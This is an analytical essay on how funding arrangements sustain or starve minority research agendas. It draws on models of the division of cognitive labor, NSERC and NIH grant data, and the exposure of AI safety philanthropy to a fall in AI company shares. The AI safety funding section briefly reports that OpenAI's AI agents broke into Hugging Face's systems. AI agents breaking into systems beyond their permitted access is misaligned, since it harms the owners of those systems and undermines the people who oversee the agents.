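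Researchers' ambition can lead some of them to try less popular methods without a funder's help. If everyone who uses the successful method has an equal chance at a prize, some people will leave the crowded method for better odds. In the example, two of the 20 would switch, which raises the community's chance of success about halfway from its level under unanimity to the best possible level. A funder could pay for the other five needed to reach that level. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argued that the custom of rewarding only the first discoverer also helps to distribute effort efficiently, especially where a second success would add little.

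Neither model is a safe guide to actual numbers. Kitcher assumes scientists know each method's odds, which he admits is an idealization. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg argue that slightly weakening two key assumptions makes both models behave quite differently, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) adds that institutions inside and outside science, as well as incentives, affect who works on what. Changing methods is hard for a trained scientist, so departments settle much of the division when they train and hire people.

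### Giving up too early

In Kitcher's model, scientists know which method is more likely to work. Real scientists can get this wrong, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman published a model of how this happens in 2010. His scientists choose repeatedly between two methods, one of which succeeds 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. They always use the one they currently think is better, then revise their opinions based on their own results and those they hear about from colleagues. If the better method has an unlucky start, everyone may drop it, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

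Communities in which each scientist heard from only two neighbors settled on the better method more often than those in which everyone heard from everyone, because bad luck in one place did not immediately discourage the whole community. It also helped to have scientists with very strong initial opinions, who kept testing a method after a few poor results. But when these stubborn scientists also heard little from one another, they often failed to agree. Zollman concluded that diversity should last long enough for a community to test its ideas properly, and then end.

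His historical example was stomach ulcers. A bacterium is their major cause, but for decades doctors treated them mainly as a problem of excess acid. Zollman attributed this to a 1954 study in which the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer looked for bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people and found none, because his method was unsuitable. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, analyzed the English-language research of the preceding decade and found that scientists had already abandoned the bacterial hypothesis before Palmer published. They also doubt that history offers many better examples of harm from too much communication. The mechanism may well be real, but how much it matters in actual science is uncertain.

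Laboratory experiments give it some support. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reports that groups searching for the best solution to a difficult problem sometimes do better when their members see less of each other's work. Diversity has little value on easy problems and delays agreement on hard ones.

Scientists need to read one another's papers, but a funder can still have several people award grants without conferring, or keep funding researchers who are too stubborn to follow the majority. Discovery Grants kept funding Yoshua Bengio, who was one such researcher.

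### Lotteries and equal shares

Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* adds a funder to this kind of model. Possible projects are squares on a map, with similar projects close together, and the height of each square is the value of what that project would discover. A scientist holds a grant for two to seven years, collects all the value of one square, leaving none for anyone else, and then applies to work on the best neighboring square. Newcomers apply from random places on the map. About one applicant in five succeeds.

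Avin ran the model for 50 simulated years under several funding rules. Under one, which resembled peer review, the funder chose the most valuable projects, but only from those close to earlier work, because reviewers could not judge the rest. Another was a lottery. A third, which he called triage, gave half the grants to the best familiar projects and awarded the other half by lottery among unfamiliar ones.

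On large maps in Avin's model, the lottery did significantly better than peer review, which kept sending researchers back to areas near past discoveries. Triage also beat peer review, even when reviewers could see twice as far as Avin considered realistic. A funder who could see the whole map would have done better still by picking the best projects, so the case for a lottery depends on how little reviewers can tell about unfamiliar work.

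Other assumptions in Avin's model favor the lottery. All scientists are equally able, so a panel can't improve results by picking more talented applicants. Rejected applicants leave for good and are replaced by newcomers with random ideas, so the field automatically gets new ideas. Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, objected that most new scientists train in existing laboratories and start out on their supervisors' topics.

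In Sakamoto's version, 20 scientists share a fixed budget. The funder gives part of it to the five who performed best in the previous round, then either awards the rest to five people by lottery or divides it equally among all 20. Scientists leave only after two consecutive rounds without doing research. When fewer than a fifth of newcomers came from other fields, equal shares led to significantly more discoveries than the lottery, because people in unpromising areas could keep working long enough to reach something valuable. When more came from outside, the lottery did slightly better.

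In Sakamoto's model with no outsiders, the best long-run policy was to award only 20% to 40% of the money by competition. At 40%, each of the five leaders gets nearly four times what each other scientist gets, but everyone gets something. Because few outsiders join minority research agendas, this is a strong theoretical argument for giving them broad base funding. A large gap in the argument is that scientists in the model explore in proportion to their money, however little they have. An agenda that needs a critical mass would do worse under equal shares than the model predicts.

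Some funders already use lotteries. *Mavericks and Lotteries*, also by Avin, covers the Explorer Grants of New Zealand's Health Research Council, the Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" grants, and the Seed Projects of a New Zealand technology program. All three aim to encourage new ideas. Supporters also hoped that lotteries would save applicants time, but Liu and colleagues (2020), whom Sakamoto cites, found that they spent as long on their proposals as before.

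Lotteries are better at starting unusual work than at sustaining it. A researcher with a one-in-five chance of winning each five-year grant has less than a 1% chance of being funded for fifteen straight years. By comparison, at NSERC's 2025 success rates, a new researcher has about a 32% chance of winning a first Discovery Grant and then renewing it twice.

Some fields need more exploration than others. In *Existential Risk, Creativity and Well-Adapted Science* (2019), the philosopher Adrian Currie argued that research on existential risks, threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, needs a great deal. Such risks often come from new technologies, and scientists have few precedents to study. Currie thinks science as now organized gives people too little reason to be creative, and that incentives, including funding, should suit the problem being studied.

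This is plausible, but someone still has to recognize creative work. Avin notes that agencies with special budgets for high-risk research often use peer review to choose projects too, but give the reviewers different instructions.

### What reviewers do with unusual proposals

In an experiment reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 142 reviewers to evaluate 15 medical research proposals, so that hostile reviewers would not all end up with the same kind of proposal. They measured novelty by comparing each proposal's key terms with the existing literature. According to Avin, scores were highest when about half of the terms were new, and dropped steeply when more than 70% were.

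Reviewers therefore favored proposals with some novelty but penalized highly novel ones. They were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, so filling a panel with specialists may not help an unusual idea. There were only 15 proposals, though, so the steep drop for highly novel ones depends on a handful of them.

Panels also judge proposals better than supporters of lotteries sometimes suggest. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 grants that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. Among scientists with similar records, grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact papers. Replacing such panels with a pure lottery would probably reduce the impact of the funded research. But the study covered only funded proposals, so it can't show what the rejected ones would have produced.

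Chance still plays a large part in individual decisions, so a panel can be right on average yet treat many applicants near the cutoff almost arbitrarily. Graves and colleagues (2011), whose results Sakamoto reports, resampled Australian reviewers' scores for health research proposals to simulate 1,000 panel decisions on each. Of the 620 proposals that had won funding, only 255 won every time.

A panel that rejected every unfashionable idea could still look like a good judge of impact, because such ideas attract few citations. Douglas (2026) complains more broadly that hardly anyone has evaluated research funding systems by their public benefits, such as better health.

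### Eminent scientists and narrow topics

Outsiders may stay away from a field even when no reviewer turns them down. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. After a star's death, former collaborators published about 20% fewer papers in the field, while other scientists published about 8% more. The outsiders' papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Few of the stars had been in a position to block rivals' grants or papers, so outsiders seem to have stayed away mostly because they were reluctant to challenge them.

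A concentrated bet can create such a star. Funding that makes one laboratory dominant in a minority research agenda may discourage people with a different approach to the same problem. The star's death could also do more damage than in these established fields, because a dismissed agenda may have no outsiders waiting to enter it.

Grants in many countries are already quite concentrated. Madsen (2021), in *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?*, reports that about 10% of researchers and institutions receive 40% of the money in Denmark, the United States, Britain, Quebec and China. NSERC divided its Discovery Grants more equally than this in the mid-2000s, but a single program usually looks more equal than a country's funding as a whole.

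Madsen examined some 65,000 British and Danish grants and found that concentrated funding and thematic targeting, in which funders reserve money for chosen subjects, were both associated with a narrower range of research topics. This does not prove that concentration causes the narrowing. A government that decides to build up one subject will often give large grants to the few people already working on it, so the same decision both concentrates funding and narrows the range of topics.

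Having more funders does not necessarily widen the range of research that gets funded. *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* (Kladakis, Aagaard and Hansen, 2022) describes the grants of 15 major Danish funders. The top fifth of grantees held 75% of the money. Public and private funders largely favored the same few research areas, so a scientist whose subject the public councils neglected could expect limited help from the foundations.

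Kladakis and colleagues also interviewed ten biomedical researchers at the University of Copenhagen. Those in an ordinary department tended to struggle for money, while those in two foundation-funded centers had much easier access to it. The researchers in the centers acknowledged that this was partly because they worked in areas the main funders favored. The interviewees felt considerable pressure to adapt their research to the money available, though to very different degrees. Ten interviews can't show how much the research changed.

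### How much a high success rate protects

A panel that funds most applicants has little power to exclude anyone. Suppose reviewers' scores follow a bell curve, and reviewers mark down unusual proposals by half a standard deviation. Unusual proposals of equal merit would then succeed 9% of the time at an agency that funds 20% of applicants, and 43% of the time at NSERC's 2025 success rate of 63%. The same prejudice reduces unusual applicants' chances by more than half at the selective agency and by about a third at NSERC.

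But a grant holder has to face the panel again every five years, so even a modest penalty adds up over several renewals. As an illustration, the same markdown of half a standard deviation in each competition would cut a new researcher's chance of fifteen unbroken years of funding from about 32% to 12%. A broad base therefore gives unfashionable researchers a good chance of getting started but a much smaller chance of staying funded, unless the panel treats renewals differently.

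Judging applicants by their record helped Geoffrey Hinton, whom reviewers admired while most of his field doubted his idea. But it is likely to hurt a less famous scientist on an unpopular topic, who will have fewer citations, fewer invitations and perhaps fewer students for the same amount of good work. NSERC's merit bins increase this risk because they ignore the applicant's previous grant.

A funder could reduce the penalty by asking reviewers to judge only whether an applicant is competent and active, not how promising the topic looks. But it would then also fund more dull research.

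### One patron or several

A single patron, as in the ARPA model, can fund a scientist whom every panel would reject, but the patron's decision can't be appealed. A scientist turned down by the only possible patron may have nowhere else to go, while one who loses a Discovery Grant can at least apply again.

Regranting gives an idea more than one chance at funding. If one expert in ten likes an idea, and ten grantmakers form their opinions independently, the chance that at least one of them likes it is 65%. If all ten think alike, the chance is still 10%. The benefit depends on choosing grantmakers who disagree, and the Danish evidence suggests that separate organizations can easily end up with the same tastes.

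A funder could recruit regranters from different fields and ask them to decide before seeing one another's choices, just as Zollman's scientists did better when they heard from fewer colleagues. Some regranters will then support ideas that the others rightly consider bad. An idea funded this way will still need someone to renew the grant, which a regranter with a one-year budget cannot promise.

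## What budget cuts do to each arrangement

When its budget is cut, a broad program can make every grant smaller or make fewer grants. A funder with a few concentrated bets can shrink every group, or close some and keep the others fully funded. Smaller grants keep everyone in the program but may leave each researcher unable to pay a student. Closing a laboratory protects the others but scatters people who may have taken years to bring together.

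### How NSERC's success rate fell

Discovery Grants became much harder to get between 2002 and 2010, although no large budget cut caused this. Research Money's *Success rates continue downward spiral with latest NSERC Discovery Grants competition* (2010) gives success rates of 87% in 2002 (when new money was arriving), 71% in 2008, 63.5% in 2009 and 58% in 2010. The 2002 figure is uncertain, because Research Money had put it at 80% a year earlier and the counts in NSERC's *2012 Competition Statistics Discovery Grants Program* give 84%. The table uses NSERC's counts, which cover only individual grants.

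| Competition | Applications | Awards | Success rate, all | Early-career | Renewing a grant | Established, no grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2,829 | 2,372 | 84% | 77% | 95% | 58% |
| 2008 | 3,334 | 2,396 | 72% | 60% | 88% | 37% |
| 2009 | 3,172 | 2,057 | 65% | 59% | 80% | 34% |
| 2010 | 3,279 | 1,917 | 58% | 59% | 72% | 29% |
| 2012 | 3,430 | 2,135 | 62% | 62% | 78% | 36% |

Until 2008, NSERC's success rate fell because more people applied. It made almost the same number of awards in 2008 as in 2002, but had about 500 more applicants. Universities had been hiring heavily, and many older professors kept their laboratories going after mandatory retirement ended. The average grant also lost 13% of its value after inflation between 2002-03 and 2007-08, by NSERC's figures.

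The 2009 reform explains the next drop. Fewer people applied that year and there was slightly more money per application, but the number of awards fell by 14%. NSERC's *2009 Competition Statistics Discovery Grants Program* (2009) shows the average grant rising from C$29,818 to C$34,311 as panels began using merit bins. At the 2008 average, the same money would have paid for about 2,380 grants, for a success rate of about 73%.

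The success rate fell in 2010 mainly because there was less money to award. The program's total budget was flat, but the amount awarded in that year's competition fell from C$70.9 million to C$64.3 million, according to NSERC's *2010 Competition Statistics Discovery Grants Program* (2010). This alone would have lowered the success rate by about six percentage points. Extra applications lowered it by another two, and slightly smaller grants raised it by two.

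Some of the extra applications came from rejected researchers who tried again. The share of returning applicants probably grew much less than Research Money reports (27% of the 2010 competition, compared with 9% to 11% in 2003 to 2005). The 27% appears to cover all established researchers without a grant, including first-time applicants, and by NSERC's counts that group already made up 23% to 25% of the competition in 2003 to 2005.

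Before the reform, tighter budgets mostly hurt applicants who didn't already have a grant. Between 2002 and 2008, the success rate fell by 21 percentage points for established researchers without a grant and by 17 for early-career researchers, but by only about 7 for those renewing. After the reform, grant holders were hit instead. NSERC refused about 243 renewals in 2008, 396 in 2009 and 542 in 2010. Early-career researchers did no worse, partly because NSERC had a minimum target of 50% for them. A refused renewal is especially damaging for a minority research agenda because it can break up a working laboratory already training students.

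Small universities and some disciplines also suffered. At Laurentian University in northern Ontario, 15 of 38 applicants (39%) won grants in 2009 and 7 of 33 (21%) in 2010. The University of Toronto's success rate in 2010 was 71%. Mathematicians' success rate fell from 77% to 64% in the first year of the reform, and many pure mathematicians had no other grant.

NSERC could instead have funded 71% of applicants in 2010 by reducing the average grant to about C$27,000, 10% below the 2008 level. A grant of that size would still have paid for one graduate student. This would probably have been safer for unfashionable research, at least in fields where a base grant covers the costs.

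CAUT's *NSERC Discovery Grants Spiral Downward* (2010) blamed the decline on both underfunding and NSERC's deliberate selectivity, and the numbers support both complaints. CAUT also noted that Discovery Grants had fallen from two thirds of NSERC's budget in 1978 to about a third. An agency can therefore let its broad base funding shrink as a share of its budget even while that budget grows.

The success rate is an imperfect measure of the damage because it rises when rejected applicants stop applying, even if no more people get grants. NSERC's vice-president, Isabelle Blain, expected them to try three to five times and then stop. A drop in applications doesn't explain the partial recovery by 2012, though, since more people applied that year than in 2010. NSERC awarded slightly more money in 2012 and made smaller grants, averaging C$31,244.

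NIH went through a faster squeeze in fiscal year 2025. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) shows that spending on research project grants rose by 3%, but the number of new and renewed grants fell by 20.5% and the success rate dropped from 18.5% to 13.0%. Applications had grown by 13%, the average grant was larger, and NIH paid for more grants several years in advance, which left less money for others. By the end of June 2026, new and renewed awards of all kinds were still 22% below the same point in fiscal year 2024, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking NIH Awards in FY 2026 (Oct. 1-June 30)* (2026).

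A real budget cut would have hit Canadian applicants harder. NSERC commits each Discovery Grant for up to five years, so the C$64.3 million it awarded in 2010 was less than a fifth of the program's C$350 million. If the government had cut the program by 10% that year and NSERC had honored its existing grants, the money available to applicants would have fallen by more than half. Long grants protect researchers on a minority agenda who have just renewed, but do little for them if all their grants end in the year of a cut.

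### Late renewals

Even a short interruption can drive people out of research. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied R01s, NIH's standard research grants, but only those that NIH eventually renewed. More than 20% of these had a gap of over 30 days between the old money and the new, and half of those gaps lasted at least 88 days. Some gaps arose because scientists had to revise and resubmit their applications, and others because Congress passed the budget late, which delayed new and renewed grants but not those already under way.

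Tham and colleagues matched the grants to payments by 33 universities and then to tax records, so they could follow everyone a laboratory had paid, including technicians and students. They compared how people's careers changed in interrupted laboratories and in similar laboratories whose money arrived on time. Before the interruption, the interrupted laboratories did not look weaker than the others, and those with only one R01 had published somewhat more than their counterparts.

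The main results cover about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories with a single R01. A funding gap raised people's chance of having no US earnings by 3 percentage points, or about 40%, and the effect lasted at least five years. The increase was 6.1 points for graduate students and postdocs. About half of those who dropped out of US employment seem to have left the country, and most published less or stopped publishing. People who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than their counterparts in laboratories without a funding gap.

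Faculty employment did not change, probably because faculty had long contracts and university salaries. A delay of a few months therefore left professors in their jobs but drove away some of the people who might have continued their work. The AI bust of the 1980s had a similar effect.

Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than shorter ones, which suggests that universities could not cover even a brief loss of money. Six laboratory heads interviewed by Tham and colleagues said emergency funding from their universities was usually too small to save jobs. One said a technician had already taken another job by the time the grant arrived. A funder could probably prevent some of these losses cheaply by deciding on renewals well before the old grant ends.

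In 1,200 laboratories with more than one R01, a funding gap had no measurable effect on anyone's employment or earnings. Their heads could move salaries to another grant while they waited. These laboratories were also about twice as large, but separate grants with different end dates probably provided most of the protection. A laboratory that gets $2 million a year from one grant has only one renewal date, so the result is not a clear argument for concentrated funding. Separate grants would provide less protection if NIH cut all its grants at once.

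### Finding other money

A 2011 study by the economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren found that failing to win an NIH grant had little effect on how much scientists published. It compared applicants for R01 grants between 1980 and 2000 whose scores fell near the cutoff for funding. Winning a grant led to only about one extra paper over the next five years, an increase of 7%. Jacob and Lefgren thought the most likely explanation was that the unsuccessful applicants had found money elsewhere.

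This is compatible with what Tham and colleagues found, because Jacob and Lefgren measured the applicants' own publications, and a professor can keep publishing after a technician or a postdoc has left. Early-career applicants are also more vulnerable. Physics World reports that those who narrowly missed an NIH grant were 13% more likely to disappear from the NIH system over the next ten years, although the setback seemed to strengthen the careers of some who stayed. A large field may gain as much from those whose careers improve as it loses from those who leave, but an agenda with eight researchers could lose the only person likely to carry it on.

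The scientists Jacob and Lefgren studied were also looking for money while other funders were still making grants. In a downturn, more scientists compete for less money. Suppose a scientist applies to three funders, each of which independently approves 30% of applications. The chance of at least one grant is 66%. If all three halve their approval rates, the chance falls to 39%, and if they also choose the same applicants, it falls to 15%. A scientist in Canada without a Discovery Grant may have even fewer alternatives, because other programs often expect applicants to hold one.

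Recent American cuts show how hard it can be to replace a grant. NIH terminated 2,291 active grants and withdrew $2.45 billion between February and August 2025, according to *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira et al., 2026). More than 70 researchers told ProPublica that they could not continue their projects. One had to pause a study while she looked for other funding. People who contact a news organization are not a representative sample, so it is unclear how many others found replacement money.

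Several public funders give limited protection if they all depend on the same government. *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain Survey Evidence from 2025-2026* (2026) surveyed young scientists about ROSES, NASA's call for research proposals, which came out months late in 2025. About 43% said the delay had affected their careers, and 69% said the same of delayed or canceled money from any government agency. These are the scientists' own judgments, but they suggest that many people unaffected by one agency's problems were affected by another's.

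Universities might make up part of the loss, but they would have to choose whom to help. *The Potential for an Innovation Winter* (2026) estimates that a 40% fall in outside funding would leave more than half the faculty with minimal research funding at almost half of the top US research universities. It predicts that universities would reserve their own research money for a few researchers who seem likely to win outside grants. In that case, a broad arrangement would become a concentrated one, and researchers on unfashionable topics would rarely be chosen. The 40% fall is only a scenario. The administration proposed cutting NASA's science budget by 47% for fiscal year 2026, but Congress rejected most of that year's proposed science cuts, as *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (2026) notes.

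Teaching is a more dependable fallback, though researchers at independent institutes don't have it. Some physics graduate students became teaching assistants when federal cuts ended their research posts, according to *Existential dread* (2026). They had less time for research, but they kept an income and stayed in their departments. Universities need teachers even when research grants are scarce, so teaching budgets are less likely to fall at the same time.

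### Twenty agendas and half the money

A simple calculation shows when each arrangement holds up better. Suppose two funders each spend $16 million a year, and then both lose half their budgets. Before the cut, one supports twenty agendas, each with eight researchers on grants of $100,000 a year. The other supports eight agendas at $2 million each.

Suppose the broad funder keeps each researcher with a probability of one half, and an agenda needs at least three of its eight people to survive. Of the 256 equally likely ways to keep or cut eight people, 1 keeps nobody, 8 keep one person and 28 keep two, so 37 end the agenda. Each agenda's chance of survival is 1 − 37/256, or about 0.86, so about 17 of the twenty should survive. If the funder cuts whole agendas instead, ten survive with all their researchers. The concentrated funder can keep four agendas at $2 million each or all eight at $1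 million each.

The table shows how many agendas would survive if they needed more people or more money, assuming the concentrated funder keeps all eight groups at half their former size.

| What each agenda needs | Broad, researchers cut independently | Broad, whole agendas cut | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three researchers | 17 | 10 | 8 |
| Five researchers | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| $1 million a year | 0 | 0 | 8 |

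The outcome depends most on the minimum viable scale. The broad funder gave each agenda only $800,000 before the cut, so it could never have sustained an agenda that needed $1 million. If an agenda needs only three people, the broad funder keeps far more agendas alive. If it needs five, spreading the cuts leaves many agendas just below the minimum, and the funder does better to close half of them deliberately. A funder that does not know the minimum could easily choose the wrong kind of cut.

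Whether the cuts are correlated matters almost as much. A panel that has turned against an idea will not treat the eight people working on it as independent cases. If each has only a one-in-four chance of keeping a grant, the agenda's chance of survival falls from 86% to 32%. The same 32% applies if the budget halves a second time and the funder again cuts at random, which would leave about six of the original twenty agendas. A funder that closes ten of twenty agendas will probably close the least popular ones first, so the ten that survive may include few minority agendas or none.

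The calculation also depends on who pays the salaries. The broad funder could keep all 160 researchers by halving every grant to $50,000. All twenty agendas may survive if universities pay the researchers, but if the grants are their salaries, most will have to find other work and perhaps no agenda will survive. Salaried professors would still struggle to train successors, since $50,000 a year may not cover even one graduate student at an American university. So a funder that supplements university salaries can reasonably shrink its grants in a downturn, while one that pays people's whole income should usually give full grants to fewer people.

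Concentrated groups face a similar problem with fixed costs. If a laboratory with a $2 million budget spends $600,000 on fixed equipment and administration costs, halving its budget cuts the money for people from $1.4 million to $400,000, a loss of more than 70%. Two laboratories cut this way would have $800,000 for people between them, whereas closing one would leave the other with its full $1.4 million. The funder would keep more researchers at work by closing one laboratory, but it would have to decide which idea to give up.

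## Who pays for AI safety research and what a crash would do

Most AI safety funders are giving more every year, so few now have to decide which laboratory to close. Together they gave roughly $550 million in 2025, and by mid-2026 they looked likely to give about $1.8 billion that year. But much of the new money comes from fortunes made in AI, so a fall in the value of AI companies could force several funders to make cuts at once.

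### What the main funders gave in 2025

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Its money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The table gives public estimates of AI safety giving by Coefficient and six other funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants | Average grant | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1.8 million | $1 billion |
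| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | unknown | unknown | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 89 | $390,000 | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | unknown | unknown | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | 234 | $26,000 | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | none | none | $250 million |

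Coefficient supplied between 72% and 74% of the total, depending on whether one counts two small funds whose 2025 giving is uncertain. Longview mostly advises other philanthropists on where to give. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and his wife, Wendy, fund Schmidt Sciences, which concentrates on academic research.

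Manifund is an online platform where regrantors decide independently which projects to fund, sometimes within days. Among the four funders with known grant counts, it made 41% of the grants with just over 1% of the money. Its average grant of $26,000 is not much smaller than a Discovery Grant's yearly payment, but a Discovery Grant supplements a professor's salary. A researcher with no university post could not live on the average Manifund grant for long, let alone hire anyone.

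All these figures are rough. Coefficient's $400 million covers only its public grants. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives it to another, which then makes its own grants. The totals also include much more than technical research. For example, Astralis Foundation's call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. That is as much as Schmidt Sciences gave to AI safety in 2025.

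Very few people decide where the money goes. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that there are perhaps 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. At 2025 levels, each directed between $9 million and $18 million a year on average. Coefficient usually finds its grantees through its own research, although it also takes applications. One grantee is Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to help investigate how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. That is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in all of 2025.

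So AI safety funding already has some features of a concentrated bet. Coefficient spreads its money over a couple of hundred grants, but a researcher whose agenda it dislikes has to compete for the quarter of the field's funding that comes from other funders.

### Governments and companies

The estimates leave out governments, whose budgets do not depend directly on the price of AI shares. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. By February 2026, the project had about £27 million, roughly what Coefficient granted to Redwood alone. Some of this also comes from AI companies, since the project's backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business.

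In November 2024 the Canadian government announced C$50 million over five years for a Canadian AI Safety Institute. That averages C$10 million a year, or about 2% of what Coefficient gave in 2025. CIFAR runs the institute's research program for outside scientists. NSERC is another possible source of funding, because a Canadian computer scientist with one of its Discovery Grants can switch to AI safety without asking permission.

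Companies also do much safety research themselves, and some help outsiders. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 per project in credits for its model-training service. Credits can remove an obstacle for an experimenter who already has a salary, but they can't be used to pay a student. A company could also easily cancel them in a bad year.

### Money that moves with AI shares

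Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) traces how the value of the company's charitable commitments moves with its share price. The shares were offered at $83, closed their first day at $97.17, and had fallen to $87.64 two trading days later. TechCrunch had valued the commitments at about $156 billion when the shares were near $95, and the same calculation gave $144 billion at $87.64.

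That total has two main parts. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $82 billion at the end of the first day and about $74 billion on November 23, a loss of about $8 billion in two trading days.

The rest is shares that employees have pledged, plus the company's match. For each share a longer-serving employee pledges, Anthropic adds three. If one of these employees has pledged 10,000 shares, charities can expect 40,000, worth $3.3 million at the offer price. If the price then falls by 80%, they will get $664,000. The match doesn't protect charities from the fall, because it is also in Anthropic shares.

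Many employees can't yet reduce this risk by selling. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that they cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic's seven co-founders may have to wait until November 2027 for some of theirs. They have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price and not included in TechCrunch's total. In its IPO filing, the company called these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. A crash in the next few months would shrink the gifts before most of the donors could sell their shares.

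Some employees will put their shares into donor-advised funds, accounts that hold a gift until the donor chooses a charity. These have no annual payout requirement, so the money may reach researchers slowly. The delay could be useful in a downturn if donors sell the shares early and keep the proceeds in safer investments. If they keep the Anthropic shares instead, they will have less to give just when other funders are cutting back.

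Not all of this is money for AI safety. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Anthropic intends to keep much of its safety and interpretability research inside the company. The Public Benefit Fund is for other kinds of giving, possibly including help with AI's effects on jobs. Independent safety researchers will probably depend more on what individual employees choose to support.

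The older donors own AI shares as well. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reports that they moved a $500 million stake into a nonprofit vehicle that would reinvest the returns. Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026) quotes a New York Times article reporting that the stake was worth billions by the time of the share sale. The couple made the transfer so that they would not profit personally, but the nonprofit's wealth will still rise and fall with Anthropic for as long as it keeps the shares.

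The OpenAI Foundation is even less diversified. Its wealth is essentially a 26% stake in OpenAI, which Olson values at about $130 billion. It gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and may give $250 million in 2026, which would make the list of funders look more varied but increase the field's dependence on AI companies. Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to give $20 million in 2026, may bring fresh judgment, but it is not a new source of wealth, because its first money comes partly from Tallinn and Moskovitz.

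### Halving the largest funder

If Coefficient had given half as much in 2025, the field would have lost $200 million, more than the $141 million to $154 million that all the other listed funders gave together. To fill the gap, those funders would have had to more than double their giving in a year when their own investments might also have been falling. The British and Canadian governments would have replaced only about a third of the loss even if they had spent their entire multi-year budgets at once.

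The same test is less alarming on the 2026 projections, because Coefficient's expected share falls to about 56% and the other funders expect to give nearly $800 million between them. But a crash in AI shares would affect other funders too. If every funder gave half of what it planned, the total would drop from $1.8 billion to about $900 million, still more than 60% above the 2025 level. An 80% cut would leave about $360 million, a third less than in 2025.

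Even a return to the spending of a year or two earlier would be disruptive, because by then organizations will have hired people and signed leases based on the larger budgets. A laboratory that grew from ten people to thirty would have to dismiss twenty to return to its old size. It might also lose some of the original ten, as NIH-funded laboratories lost technicians and postdocs over delays of a few months. Newer agendas would be especially exposed if all their funding had come from the 2026 money.

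But giving need not fall as far as wealth. If the OpenAI Foundation's stake lost 80% of its value, it would still be worth $26 billion, and $250 million would be about 1% of that. The foundation could keep its AI safety grants at the planned level for many years, provided it could sell some shares and its trustees still wanted to make the grants. After such a fall, Anthropic's pledged shares would also be worth far more than the whole field spends. So the main danger for AI safety may be that donors who have lost most of their fortunes become cautious, or decide that other causes need the money more.

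Optimistic projections also assume that donors find enough good projects to support. Stan reports that in September 2026 Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both sold shares to the public. Even then, large sums can sit unused, and Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". If the money arrives slowly, researchers will have less funding to lose in a crash, and donors may have more left afterward.

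### How likely is a crash?

In October 2026 Manifund founder Austin Chen asked roughly five people with relevant knowledge how likely the leading AI companies were to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), one of them, who is generally optimistic about the companies, answers that the chance is "not that low". This person mentions that Claude's estimate was 10% and says their own guess would have been higher. Another suggests asking AI systems for a forecast, since they are now so good at forecasting.

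These are guesses from a handful of people invited to comment on a list of questions, not survey results. But even a 10% chance would be high for anyone planning over a long period. If the chance stayed at 10% in every two years, there would be about a 55% chance of at least one such crash during a fifteen-year research agenda. Smaller falls are more likely. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost about half its value in 2022.

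Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth in AI, and perhaps that much of the economy depends on AI too. One respondent had heard from Anthropic employees that an AI slowdown would bring down the economy, but did not know whether to believe it. If the economy does depend that heavily on AI, donors who swapped their AI shares for shares in other industries would be only partly protected from a crash. Governments would also collect less tax and might cut research budgets, so public money would be a less reliable backup than it seems.

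### Losing sympathy along with the money

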